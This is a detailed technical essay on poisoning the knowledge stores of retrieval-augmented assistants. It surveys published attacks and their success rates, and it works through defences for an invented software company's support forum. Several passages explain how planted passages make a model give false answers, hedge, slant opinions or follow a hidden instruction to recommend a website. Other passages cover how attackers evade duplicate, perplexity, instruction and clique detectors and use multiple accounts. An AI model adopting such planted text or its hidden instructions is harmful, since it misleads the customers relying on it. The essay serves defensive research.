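Planted text can meet the generation condition because of behaviour that operators want. They use retrieval so that the model will prefer a current document to what it learned in training, but the model has no separate way to tell a correction from a deliberate falsehood. *DenialRAG* notes that models trained to follow instructions often follow retrieved text that contradicts their own knowledge, provided the text is coherent and sounds authoritative.

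Many models behave this way, so an attacker can test planted text on a different model from the one they are targeting. *PoisonedRAG* used GPT-4 to write the false claims, then checked whether GPT-4 gave the wrong answer when given them. Each text took fewer than three attempts on average, and the texts also worked on models from other companies.

### Why the share of the top five matters more than the share of the store

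Five planted passages are only 0.01% of the invented company's 50,000 passages, but if they are the five that the search returns, the model reads nothing else about the question.

Adding another 50,000 passages about unrelated products would halve the attacker's share of the store but leave the answer unchanged. A larger store protects an answer only if it contains more good passages on that subject, because those raise the score a planted passage has to beat. For an error that appeared yesterday, most of the five retrieved passages barely match the question, so a planted post could easily outscore them.

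Results in *PoisonedRAG* fit this account. The attack succeeded more often when more of the five retrieved passages were planted, and its success rate was very high when more than three were. When the search returned 50 passages, about 10% of them planted, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one set of questions.

But a small share of planted text can be enough if it is persuasive. *DenialRAG* tested one planted passage among 19 genuine ones, and Mistral-7B still gave the wrong answer in 93% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 83%. In groups of five passages, the position of the planted one made little difference. The researchers inserted the passage themselves, so the figures don't measure how often the search would find it. Both models are also small. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that genuine passages will stop a false one from changing the answer.

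### PoisonedRAG: five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* used three public question sets, each with its own store of documents. The Natural Questions and HotpotQA stores come from Wikipedia, and the MS MARCO store comes from web pages found through Bing. The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, and GPT-4 invented a wrong answer for each question. They planted five texts per question. One part of each text was meant to match the question, and the other, about 30 words long, stated the false claim. The search returned five passages per question.

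The table gives the black-box results. The last column covers eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna.

| Questions | Genuine passages in the store | Five texts as a share of the store | Planted share of the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.00019% | 96% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.0001% | 100% | 93–99% |
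| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.00006% | 89% | 89–96% |

The black-box attack succeeded 94–100% of the time with PaLM 2 on the copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages. More elaborate designs resisted it somewhat better. Two systems that assess the retrieved text before using it gave the wrong answer in 73–87% of cases, and an agent that could search several times did so in 52–72%.

The success rates are probably a little too high. The software counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response then rejected it. When the researchers read the GPT-4 responses to Natural Questions themselves, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. The models are also old, all from 2023 or earlier.

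The researchers also asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted. Planted texts appeared in the search results for 0.3% of these and changed none of the answers. If somebody planted five posts about PDF export at the invented company, the assistant's average answer quality would hardly change, so the company would notice only if it checked that question.

### Attacks with a single document

A moderator might notice five new posts that all match the same question, so later papers study attacks that use only one. A single passage doesn't need to score as high to be retrieved, but it usually shares the context with four genuine ones, so it has to be more convincing.

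*DenialRAG* compares five such attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of the same three collections. It includes only questions that the assistant answered correctly before the attack. The planted text could be at most 100 words long. With one text instead of five, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded in 25–73% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

The other attacks differ mainly in the argument used in the passage. The researchers' own attack mentions the correct answer and explains why it is supposedly a mistake. Removing that denial lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points on average. AuthChain, the attack from *One Shot Dominance*, invents expert or institutional support. A fourth attack, CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as out of date, and the fifth uses a direct instruction. The averages below cover four cheaper models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B,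 GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) and four stronger ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash).

| How the planted passage argues | Cheaper models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer (*PoisonedRAG*, one text) | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| Cites invented authorities | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Gives a direct instruction | 77.8% | 57.8% |
| Says the correct answer is out of date | 76.5% | 64.7% |
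| Names the correct answer and denies it | 83.5% | 53.2% |

Every attack was less successful on the stronger models, but all of them still worked. A newer model isn't reliably safer either. The direct instruction succeeded in 91–99% of cases on GPT-5.2 and 53–57% on GPT-5.5, but on GPT-5.5 the claim that the correct answer was out of date succeeded in 69–91%. Greater ability can even help the attacker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InceptionRAG* that larger models were more vulnerable to a false conclusion that follows only from combining several passages.

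The "out of date" result should worry a software company most. A model's training may have included what used to be the correct answer, but it can't show whether that answer has since changed. *DenialRAG* suggests this is why the attack still works on stronger models. The paper doesn't test that explanation separately, but it is plausible. Support answers change with every release, so a forum post saying that the old fix no longer works looks normal.

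#### How much a small test store flatters an attack

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also disguise the false claim as an update, with an invented story about what changed and who confirmed it. They tested one text per question on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attack succeeded in 61–91% of cases, compared with 22–46% for the *PoisonedRAG* attack when it also used one text instead of five.

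However, their stores were tiny. The only genuine passages in them were those that the question collections listed as relevant: 115 to 127 for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. All 100 planted texts went into the same index, so they made up almost half of the store for Natural Questions and a third for HotpotQA.

MS MARCO is the most realistic of the three, with about 1% planted, and it had the lowest success rate, at 61–63%. The search found at least one planted text for only 66% of its questions, but for all questions in the other two stores. So when the search did return a planted text, the model gave the false answer at least nine times out of ten, which means retrieval limited the attack. Lu and colleagues also tested samples of the HotpotQA store with 1,000 to 100,000 genuine passages. Store size affected their attack less than it affected a simple version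 of CorruptRAG, but these were single runs.

Their results also show that a high rank isn't enough for an attack to succeed. On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90% of questions under the *PoisonedRAG* attack, which succeeded in 30–46% of cases. Under *ToxicRAG*, a planted text ranked first for only 47% of questions, yet the attack succeeded in 86–91% of cases. The comparison is rough, because Lu and colleagues drew a separate random sample of questions for each attack and ran each test once. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a persuasive text can influence the answer more from third place than a clumsy one ranked first.

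### When the attacker doesn't know the exact question

In the tests so far, the customer asks exactly the question that the attacker prepared for, but real customers describe the same problem in different words. One writes that PDF export hangs, and another that she "can't save as PDF".

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that earlier papers overstate the danger, both for this reason and because many earlier tests used documents too short to be split during ingestion. When a document is split, the break can fall in the middle of the planted text, so that neither half works as intended.

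Their own attack addresses both problems. They trained a small language model to write planted texts and rewarded it when a text worked for several phrasings of a question. They also cut each text at a random point and rewarded the model if at least one of the two pieces still worked. They used three public embedding models and a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters as stand-ins for the unknown target.

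The target system split texts into 128-token pieces and gave its model three passages. On questions about Harry Potter, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one planted text succeeded 88% of the time. AuthChain, the best of the four earlier attacks tested, succeeded 54% of the time, although its texts were almost four times as long. In the *DenialRAG* tests, AuthChain had succeeded 75–83% of the time on a similar Llama model. Those tests used different questions, so splitting texts into pieces may explain only part of the drop.

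When the researchers reworded the questions, their own attack lost 7% and the earlier ones lost another 40–50%. *PoisonedRAG* reports a much smaller drop, from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, perhaps because it planted five texts instead of one. The texts from *Confundo* also worked on models not used in the training, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with success rates of 86–92%.

At the invented company, cutting documents into passages would give little protection, since a short forum post becomes a single passage. The variety in how customers phrase their questions would help more against a careless attacker, but a careful one can read the forum to see how thousands of customers have worded theirs.

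#### When the attacker doesn't even know the topic

*POISONCRAFT* goes further and assumes the attacker knows neither the questions nor their subjects. The attacker collects sample questions on many subjects and optimises each planted text to score well on a large group of them. The optimisation requires full access to the retriever, but the paper reports that texts made for one retriever keep some of their effect on others.

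It also requires many more texts. *POISONCRAFT* sets the limit at 0.5% of the store, or 5,000 texts in a store of a million passages. At the invented company, the limit would be 250, a quarter of a normal day's contributions. Somebody should notice that many odd posts, so the attacker might have to spread them over weeks.

An attacker who knows the question therefore needs to plant only a text or two and can ignore the retriever, but one who doesn't must know the retriever and plant many texts.

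| Attack | What the attacker knows about the question | What the attacker knows about the retriever | Planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, black-box | Exact wording | Nothing | 5 per question |
| *PoisonedRAG*, white-box | Exact wording | Everything | 5 per question |
| *DenialRAG* | Exact wording, and the correct answer | Nothing | 1 per question |
| *ToxicRAG* | Exact wording | Nothing | 1 per question |
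| *Confundo* | Meaning, but not wording | Nothing | 1 per question |
| *POISONCRAFT* | Nothing | Everything | Up to 0.5% of the store |

For a support assistant, attacks that require knowing the question in advance are the more realistic threat. Anyone can guess that customers will ask how to reset a password, and attackers can find many other likely questions in forum thread titles.

### Aims other than a false answer

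A planted passage always has to rank high enough to be retrieved, but the attacker may want something other than a particular wrong answer. A different goal changes only the test inside the bracket in the formula.

An attacker can instead make the assistant refuse to answer. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) credit Shafran and colleagues (2025) with showing that a single planted document can do this. Refusals are easy to spot, though, because an operator that logs answers can count how often the assistant declines.

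Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues study a less obvious version of this attack, in which the assistant replies fluently and at length but never commits to an answer. Their planted document suggests that sources conflict or that the matter is unclear, and the model hedges because developers train models to be cautious when uncertain. With one document per question, the attack produced such answers in more than 79% of cases and outright failures in fewer than 15%. The attacker needed more access than in *PoisonedRAG*, because the attack involves questioning the assistant and using its replies to improve the document. The main tests used Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, which are old and small.

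At the invented company, such an attack on the PDF question would produce a reply about the many possible causes of export problems. The customer would probably conclude that the documentation is poor and open a ticket. Nobody would suspect an attack, and the planted post might contain nothing a moderator could prove false.

An attacker can also slant answers. Hu and colleagues planted text to make answers to questions on controversial subjects, such as whether AI benefits humanity, negative. The share of negative answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 6% to 60%, while two earlier attacks designed for this purpose reached at most 10%. A rival of the invented company might try the same with questions about whether the product is worth its price.

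Finally, the attacker may want the model to follow a hidden instruction. In *POISONCRAFT*, the instruction is to recommend a particular website, and the rest of the answer is meant to stay correct. A reviewer who checks only whether the answer is correct would approve it. If the assistant can take actions, such as issuing refunds or changing account settings, a hidden instruction could do more damage than a false statement.

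### Do the results apply to real assistants?

All of these papers assume write access, and Lu and colleagues say plainly that whether a particular deployment grants it is outside the scope of their work. For a real system, the chance of success has another factor:

$$\Pr(\text{success})\approx\Pr(\text{indexed})\times\Pr(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{indexed})\times\Pr(\text{adopted}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

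The experiments set the first factor to 1 and measure the other two. The first factor may be close to zero for a company that indexes only its own manuals, and a 97% success rate in a paper then means very little for that company. It is close to 1 for an ordinary post on the invented company's forum.

Partial screening lowers this factor less than it might seem, because an attacker can try again. If each post had a 20% chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five posts got through. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a moderator who spots one bad post may look for others.

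The experiments also assume that the text enters the index more or less as the attacker wrote it. This is realistic for the forum but less so for the 12,000 ticket passages, which a program rewrites. Rewriting could make a carefully worded text less effective or make the false claim more convincing, but none of the experiments covers rewritten text.

The choice of questions is a separate weakness. Benchmark questions are short and have one factual answer, such as the number of episodes in a television season. Support questions are longer, and their answers are often procedures with several steps. *PoisonedRAG* uses closed questions because success on them is easy to measure. Attackers might find it harder to get a procedure with one harmful step into an answer intact, but the published success rates don't show whether this is true.

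In one respect, the benchmarks probably make attacks look harder than they would be in deployment. They ask general-knowledge questions, and a model has often learned the answers in training, so the planted text has to override them. But the model has usually learned nothing about why version 12.3 of a small company's software hangs on export. The security agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* similarly accepted false claims about newer vulnerabilities.

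There is much less evidence from live products. The Wikipedia chatbot in *PoisonedRAG* was the researchers' own copy, and Lu and colleagues put no planted text into any public or commercial system. In PromptArmor's demonstration, planted text did affect an answer in a real product, Slack AI, which shows that this can happen but not how often. The shop chatbots repeated genuine customer reviews, not planted text. The high success rates come from test systems, so an operator can't treat them as the chance that its own assistant will give a planted answer.

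## Deciding which contributions to accept

Every day, the hypothetical company must decide which of 1,000 contributions to index. It can authenticate the writer, record where the text came from, limit how much one writer can add, assign a trust level, screen the text, and send doubtful items to a human reviewer. The steps that take the least effort come first, and later steps use the information recorded earlier.

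The company can keep a post out of the assistant's index but leave it on the forum, where customers can still read it and reply. It can therefore be much stricter about its index than about its forum without driving honest people away.

Researchers have studied this decision far less than the attacks. Xu and colleagues surveyed 42 papers on knowledge poisoning and 56 on defences. Only four of the defence papers protect the knowledge base itself, and two of those trace bad answers after the damage is done. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance, with data poisoning attacks the largest category in the literature they sorted, at 28.4%. Experiments cover the screening of text fairly well, but to judge contributors, operators have to rely mostly on what forums and wikis have learned.

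### Authenticating the writer

The company can ask contributors for anything from an email address to an employee login. A stricter requirement makes each account harder for an attacker to get but excludes more people with something useful to say.

| Requirement | Cost to honest contributors | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A minute | Opens as many as needed |
| Phone number | Some people refuse to give one | Rents numbers |
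| Product licence | Shuts out consultants and former customers | Buys one, or signs up for a free trial |
| Employee login | Shuts out every customer | Steals one, or works there |

A licence check probably suits a support forum best, since most people with a real fix own the product. It also gives the company a payment record, which is harder to create in bulk than an email address. Waiving the check for trial users would be a mistake, because an attacker would then use trial accounts.

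Authentication identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may be using it. An attacker who steals a ten-year-old account inherits its good reputation. Authentication also doesn't vet text that an honest customer copies from elsewhere, such as a fix from an unknown blog.

### Recording provenance

Provenance is the record of who contributed a passage, when and by which route they submitted it, and what anyone has changed since. The nightly job should store this record with every passage and take it from the company's own server, since a contributor could forge anything sent by their browser. The record should include at least the account, the route, the time, the original text, the version of the program that processed it, and a link from each passage back to its source.

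Alt and colleagues similarly recommend that developers record the source of each item of training data and which version of the model it went into, and that they keep old versions so they can trace changes. The equivalent for a knowledge base is to record which nightly versions of the index contained each passage.

If the company can't tell who wrote each part of a ticket summary, it should record the whole summary as the customer's text, even if it looks official.

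The more elaborate designs that Xu and colleagues list include D-RAG, which spreads provenance and access control over a decentralised system, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. These make records harder to falsify, which matters most when several organisations share a store. A company that runs its own forum can start with a few extra database columns.

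Recording provenance takes little effort from honest contributors but reduces their privacy, especially if the company keeps network addresses. It also doesn't stop planted content by itself, because a false text can have an accurate record. Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that defences should rely more on provenance and less on spotting odd text, since recent planted texts read like everything else in the store. This seems right, because an attacker can rewrite a post in seconds but can't easily change when the account was opened.

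### Quotas, account age and reputation

A quota limits how many passages one account can add to the index in a given period. For example, the company might index at most two posts a day from any account less than a month old. Most customers would never reach that limit, because few people post three fixes in their first month. But a consultant who joins and answers twenty old questions in an afternoon would exceed it, so the company needs a way to lift the limit.

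Quotas mainly stop bulk posting. One new account whose limit stayed at two posts a day would need 125 days to plant the 250 texts that *POISONCRAFT* allows for an index of this size. But an attacker who knows the question may need only one text, which any sensible quota would allow.

Account age is another simple signal. Someone who has just decided to attack the company probably has no old account, so a waiting period blocks impulsive attackers and gives moderators time. The wait also delays the most useful newcomers, such as the customer who found the PDF fix and may have registered only to share it.

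An account earns reputation through posts that nobody removed, answers marked as correct, and votes from other users. This takes more work than waiting for an account to age, and reputation gives some indication of the quality of earlier posts. However, it can't show whether the next post is true, and it favours people who post often over experts who post rarely.

#### One person with many accounts

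Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many. It weakens each of these measures in a different way.

An attacker with *n* accounts, each limited to *q* posts a day, can add *n* × *q* posts a day. In the example, 25 accounts would reduce the 125 days to five. Waiting periods limit such an attacker even less, because a hundred accounts can age in the same month as one. The attacker has to build each account's reputation separately, but the accounts can vote for each other, and a language model can write the harmless posts that build up a history.

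The company can make this harder by counting only votes from staff or from customers who have long paid for a licence. It can also look for accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address, and apply one quota to the whole group. The shared quota also restricts honest customers on the same office network, since forty employees of one client can look like one person with forty accounts. These checks will miss a patient attacker who uses separate devices and connections.

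These measures still make an attack harder, and many attackers will look for an easier target. But they don't justify indexing a post unread just because five accounts agree with it, since all five may belong to one person.

### Wikipedia's protection and review

Wikipedia has dealt with unknown contributors for over twenty years, and its rules are a useful precedent because they depend on both the writer and the page. Most pages on the English edition are open to everyone, but an administrator can restrict a page that attracts abuse. Semi-protection generally limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit.

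Pending-changes review is closer to what an assistant's operator needs. Anyone can edit a page under this setting, but an edit from a new or unregistered user waits for an experienced volunteer to accept it. Until then, readers who aren't logged in see the last accepted version. The forum and index can work the same way. A new post appears on the forum at once but stays out of the assistant's answers until someone approves it.

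Review delays edits and takes up volunteers' time. The German edition applies a similar system to nearly all its articles, and edits there can wait for days or weeks. Reviewers mainly look for vandalism and other obvious problems and don't certify that a statement is correct, so a plausible false date can pass.

Thresholds based on account age and edit count can also fail against organised groups. In 2015, English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts that volunteers had linked to one paid-editing operation. Some had first made a few harmless edits, such as adding links, to get past the limits on new accounts. A company's index is more exposed because nobody browses its passages, while Wikipedia has many readers who can see and correct a bad article.

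#### Assigning a trust level

The company can copy the idea of protecting some subjects more than others. A bad tip about menu colours does little harm, while a bad tip about backups may destroy a customer's data. The rules might look like this:

| Writer | Ordinary subjects | Backups, passwords and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Index | Index after a colleague's review |
| Licensed customer, 90 days or more, ten posts that nobody removed | Screen, then index | Send to a person |
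| New customer | Screen, then index after a short holding period | Leave out of the index |
| Unknown or mixed authors | Send to a person | Leave out of the index |

The numbers are only examples, but the table shows the drawbacks of restricting contributions. A new customer with a correct fix for a backup problem can't get it into the assistant directly. A staff member has to test the fix and put it in a staff article, and the company may not have time for this during a bad release.

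Trust levels fail when someone takes over a trusted account or spends months earning that status. Trusted people also make honest mistakes. The company still needs to screen text from trusted accounts, and it should lower an account's level if its password, country and usual subject all change within a week.

### Filters for clumsy, copied or commanding text

A text screen checks the contribution itself for signs of an attack. The oldest screens rely on planted text being badly written, copied or full of commands to the model, but it need not have any of these traits.

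*PoisonedRAG* tested four simple defences against its own attack. Two of them run when the assistant answers a question, and neither was enough. The black-box attack still succeeded 79–93% of the time when the question was reworded before the search, and the attack also worked when the search returned 50 passages instead of five. The other two defences, a perplexity filter and duplicate removal, could run before indexing.

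#### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random characters score very high and ordinary prose scores low, so a filter can reject anything above a chosen limit.

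The researchers found no perplexity limit that separated planted texts from genuine ones well. Any limit that caught most of the planted texts also rejected a large share of the genuine ones. The black-box texts consist of an ordinary question followed by a passage that GPT-4 wrote, and both parts read normally. The white-box texts, which an algorithm had adjusted to suit the retriever, were only slightly easier to spot.

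Some details of the test are unclear, because the paper says it calculated perplexity with "cl100k_base", a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but can't assign probabilities. The result is still believable, since Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with the fluent text they planted in web pages. On a support forum, the filter would probably be hardest on people who write in a second language or paste in error logs.

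#### Duplicate removal

The duplicate filter computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of every text and removed texts whose hashes matched. The attack's success rate did not change on any of the three sets of questions, for either black-box or white-box attackers. GPT-4 had written each false passage separately, so no two were identical, and even a one-character difference gives a different hash.

Removing exact copies is still worthwhile. It takes almost no work, and a customer who posts the same fix in four threads would otherwise take up four of the five places in an answer. Similarly, Alt and colleagues advise developers to avoid duplicates in training data because repetition gives some content too much weight.

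#### Instruction detectors

An instruction detector is a model trained to recognise commands aimed at another model. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two such detectors, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, on six document collections and nine attacks.

PromptGuard caught almost every text with an explicit command, but it flagged 27.9% of genuine documents on average. The rate ranged from 0.3% on a set of scientific papers to 57.5% on Wikipedia passages. At the average rate, the invented company would have to review nearly 280 genuine posts a day. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of genuine documents, but missed more than 97% of the *PoisonedRAG* texts.

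The detectors missed these texts because the texts usually contain no command. The company should still run a detector to catch hidden instructions, but it should first measure the false alarm rate on a few hundred of its own old posts, since that rate varied so much between collections. Support posts are full of commands ("delete this folder, then restart"), which may cause more false alarms than encyclopedia text does.

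### Looking for groups of similar documents

Jin and colleagues propose CleanBase, a method that compares documents with each other. The texts an attacker plants for one question are usually more alike than genuine documents, because each has to match that question and support the same answer.

The method converts every document into an embedding and links it to the ten others most similar to it. Most of these links mean nothing, since every document has ten nearest neighbours even if they aren't very near. The program therefore takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean similarity *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*, and keeps only links above

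$$\tau=\mu+2.5\,\sigma$$

It then searches for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that all link to each other, and flags every document in them. Without the threshold, the program flagged more than 99% of genuine documents in the two collections where the researchers tried this.

#### Results against known attacks

On average, CleanBase flagged less than 2% of genuine documents. It missed 5.7% of the texts from black-box *PoisonedRAG* attacks and 34.2% of those from white-box attacks, whose texts resemble each other less. Removing the flagged documents cut the black-box attack's success rate from 97% to 6% on HotpotQA, but cut the white-box attack's only from 91% to 73% on Natural Questions.

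Unlike account checks, the method compares a new post with everything already in the index, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading similar posts over several weeks or twenty accounts. It took one minute on a collection of 57,638 documents, slightly larger than the invented company's index, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel took 614.

However, the results depend heavily on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 9.6% of the black-box texts with the default model and 92.6% with ANCE, another common model. An operator would have to test the method with planted examples before relying on it.

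The researchers say that wrongly removing genuine documents hardly matters, because other documents usually contain the same information. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They wrote test questions about documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged. On large collections, PromptGuard had flagged most of these documents and CleanBase had left many of them in place, so CleanBase did well. On the scientific collection, where PromptGuard flagged few documents, the search found the right document for 100% of these questions before CleanBase ran and 78.3% afterwards.

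A support forum could make this problem worse. When an update breaks PDF export, thirty customers may describe the same hang in almost the same words, and their posts would form a clique. Deleting them would remove the best information on the bug when many customers are asking about it. The company should instead send the whole clique to a reviewer as one item.

#### Attackers who know the method

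If an attacker plants only one or two documents for a question, there is no clique and CleanBase can't find them. Jin and colleagues confirmed this on a collection of financial questions, where the method didn't reduce the success rate of attacks with up to two documents. They argue that planting so few documents makes an attack less effective, because going from five documents to two lowered the success rate of the black-box attack from 42% to 29% even without a defence.

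That trade-off applies to an attack designed for five documents. The attacks compared in *DenialRAG* need only one, so attackers already have methods that CleanBase can't detect.

An attacker can also plant several documents and make them less alike. The method finds a group of three planted documents only if all three pairs exceed the threshold. If each pair independently does so with a probability of 0.9, the method finds the group 73% of the time, but if the probability is 0.5, that falls to 13%. Jin and colleagues derive upper limits on the method's error rates, but those limits depend on the similarity of the planted documents, which the attacker controls.

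They tested two adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. The black-box attacker knew how the method works but not its settings, and used a language model to reword the planted texts. The white-box attacker knew everything and optimised the texts to match the question but not each other.

| Attacker | Planted documents that CleanBase missed | Success without a defence | Success with CleanBase |
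|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, black-box | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Adaptive, white-box | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

CleanBase barely reduced the attack's average success rate, which was 37.3% with the defence and only slightly higher without it. Success rates also varied widely around the averages, because attacks rarely worked on some of the six collections even without CleanBase. On HotpotQA, the white-box attacker succeeded 77% of the time with CleanBase running.

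The white-box version of the attack requires access to both embedding models, and the operator can at least keep its detector's model secret. The rewording attack needs only a cheap language model, but it still succeeded 52% of the time on Natural Questions.

### Spreading a claim over several documents

A reviewer who reads one post at a time may miss an attack spread across several. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026), Pereira, Maia and Praça split a false claim across five documents. Each was a neutral paragraph of about 120 words, of which only 19 to 29 served the attack. One document stated the claim briefly, while others added supporting background or blurred the difference between the right and wrong answers.

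The researchers tested the attack in 108 configurations, combining two sets of documents, three search methods, three values of top-k (2, 3 and 5), three arrangements of one or two databases, and two language models. They used a regression to estimate the average effect of each setting separately. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack success rate by 7.6 percentage points. Planting documents in two databases instead of one raised it by 11 points, while adding a second database lowered it by 8.4 points.

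These effects fit the idea that several weak hints add up once they reach the model together. An operator can't tell from them how often the attack works in a given system, because a regression effect is a difference between settings. The effects were measured on 100 pairs of benchmark questions, so they could be different for support posts.

The evidence that the attack is hard to notice is weaker. Pereira and colleagues invented a score that gives a sentence points for features such as naming the false answer, sounding like an instruction or claiming authority. Most of the text in their documents counted as normal, while an earlier direct attack triggered many more warnings. But the score largely measures how short a document's explicit claims are, and this attack keeps them short. The researchers didn't run perplexity filters, instruction detectors or CleanBase on the documents, and they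 didn't model contributor accounts.

CleanBase might detect the five documents. They all share the main terms of the question, so they could be similar enough to form a clique, but their different arguments could also make them too dissimilar. An operator could test this without much effort.

On a forum, the attacker would probably post the five documents from five accounts. Each account would stay within its quota, and each post would look like added context from a customer. Pereira and colleagues suggest that future defences check whether documents are consistent with each other and estimate how far to trust each source. The invented company could start simply, by showing reviewers the most similar recent posts, the relevant staff article and the age of each poster's account next to every new post.

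### Working the review queue

Automatic screens leave some posts that a person has to judge. Suppose that five of the company's 1,000 daily contributions are malicious, and that its combined screen catches 90% of malicious posts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Each day it flags

$$5\times0.90+995\times0.02=4.5+19.9=24.4$$

posts. Of these, 4.5 are malicious, or about 18%. At five minutes each, a reviewer needs about two hours to read them all. The screen also lets through half a malicious post a day, which is one every two days or about 180 a year.

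Most software companies can spare two hours a day for review. The posts that nobody reviews are the bigger problem, since a single text can be enough to change an answer. The reviewer will also make mistakes. A reviewer who recognises four out of five malicious posts in the queue stops 3.6 a day, and the total that gets through rises from 0.5 to 1.4 a day.

The assumed screen is also rather good. The table repeats the calculation with average rates that Jin and colleagues measured, treating the five malicious posts as black-box *PoisonedRAG* texts.

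| Screen | Posts flagged per day | Malicious posts among them | Malicious posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed screen | 24 | 4.5 | One every two days |
| PromptGuard | 281 | 3.2 | 1.8 a day |
| DataSentinel | 4 | 0.1 | 4.9 a day |
| CleanBase, all five texts on one question | 24 | 4.7 | Two a week |
| CleanBase, each text on a different question | 19 | 0 | 5 a day |

The rates come from encyclopedia articles, financial posts and scientific papers, so the company's own rates would differ. The last two rows matter most because they show that the same tool catches nearly everything or nothing, depending on whether the attacker plants five texts for one question or one text for each of five questions.

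The reviewer's work also depends on how often attacks arrive. If only one malicious post arrives every ten days, the screen still flags about 20 honest posts a day, so the reviewer reads about 220 posts for each malicious one the screen catches. People who almost never see an attack start clicking "accept" automatically. The company can mix in a few harmless test posts to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

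#### What the reviewer should do

The reviewer has to decide whether the advice is correct and safe, which may mean trying it on a test machine. A support engineer can do this, but a forum volunteer who removes spam usually can't. Alt and colleagues say the people who rate a model's answers during training should be trained and trustworthy, and suggest using several who work independently. It makes sense to review posts about backups or passwords the same way. If two reviewers each miss 20% of malicious posts, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both.

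About 20 honest contributors a day have to wait. The company should tell them that their post is visible on the forum and that the assistant will use it after a check. It should also let them contest a rejection, because a reviewer may reject a correct fix without understanding it.

When posts arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the company must decide whether to index the unread ones. If it indexes them automatically, an attacker can flood the queue to get posts in without review. Leaving them out until they are reviewed is the safer default, although it delays useful answers. Quotas help by limiting how much of the queue one account can fill.

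Reviewers would find few malicious posts by reading a random sample of unflagged ones. The 976 unflagged posts contain 0.5 malicious posts on average, so a reviewer who reads 20 a day would find one about every 98 days. Reviewers would find more by comparing new posts with the questions customers asked in the past month and reading the posts that would enter the top five for many of those questions.

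### What official guidance asks of operators

Official guidance supports most of these steps but leaves the details to the operator. OWASP, a software security non-profit, covers stored documents in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025), under vector and embedding weaknesses. It asks operators to control access, validate documents before adding them, regularly check the store for hidden or poisoned content, and accept data only from trusted and verified sources. Read literally, the last item would rule out a public forum, so a company that wants its customers' fixes has to decide how much verification is enough.

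In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and possible countermeasures. It suggests that developers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text, and design the application accordingly. Under that assumption, a post is still untrusted even after it has passed every screen. The catalogue doesn't give a procedure for accepting posts.

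The joint guidance *AI Data Security* (May 2025), from US agencies including the NSA and CISA and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations use reliable sources, track provenance and verify changes with digital signatures. A signature shows that a text has not changed since it was signed. Signatures protect staff articles and copies of outside feeds well, but they don't show whether a customer's fix is correct, because a customer can also sign a false one.

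In their German guide, Alt and colleagues ask developers to assess the credibility of every source, control who can access the data, prefer signed datasets, and draw on varied sources so that one attacker has limited influence. They wrote this for training data, where one bad text is usually a tiny part of the whole, but in a knowledge base it can be a fifth of what the model reads before it answers. The company should therefore check that the passages on each subject come from varied sources, particularly where every passage comes from customers who joined last month.

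## Timing updates so that harmful edits are caught before indexing

Suppose the invented company's nightly job copies new forum posts at 2:00 a.m. Somebody posts a false fix at 1:55, and a volunteer moderator deletes it at 2:20. The post is on the forum for 25 minutes, but it stays in the assistant's index at least until the next night. If the job never checks for deletions, the post stays there indefinitely.

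A quick moderator will usually remove a harmful post made at a random time before it is indexed. But if the attacker knows when the indexing job runs, they can post just beforehand, and the post needs to survive for only a few minutes.

### How predictable Wikipedia's snapshots were

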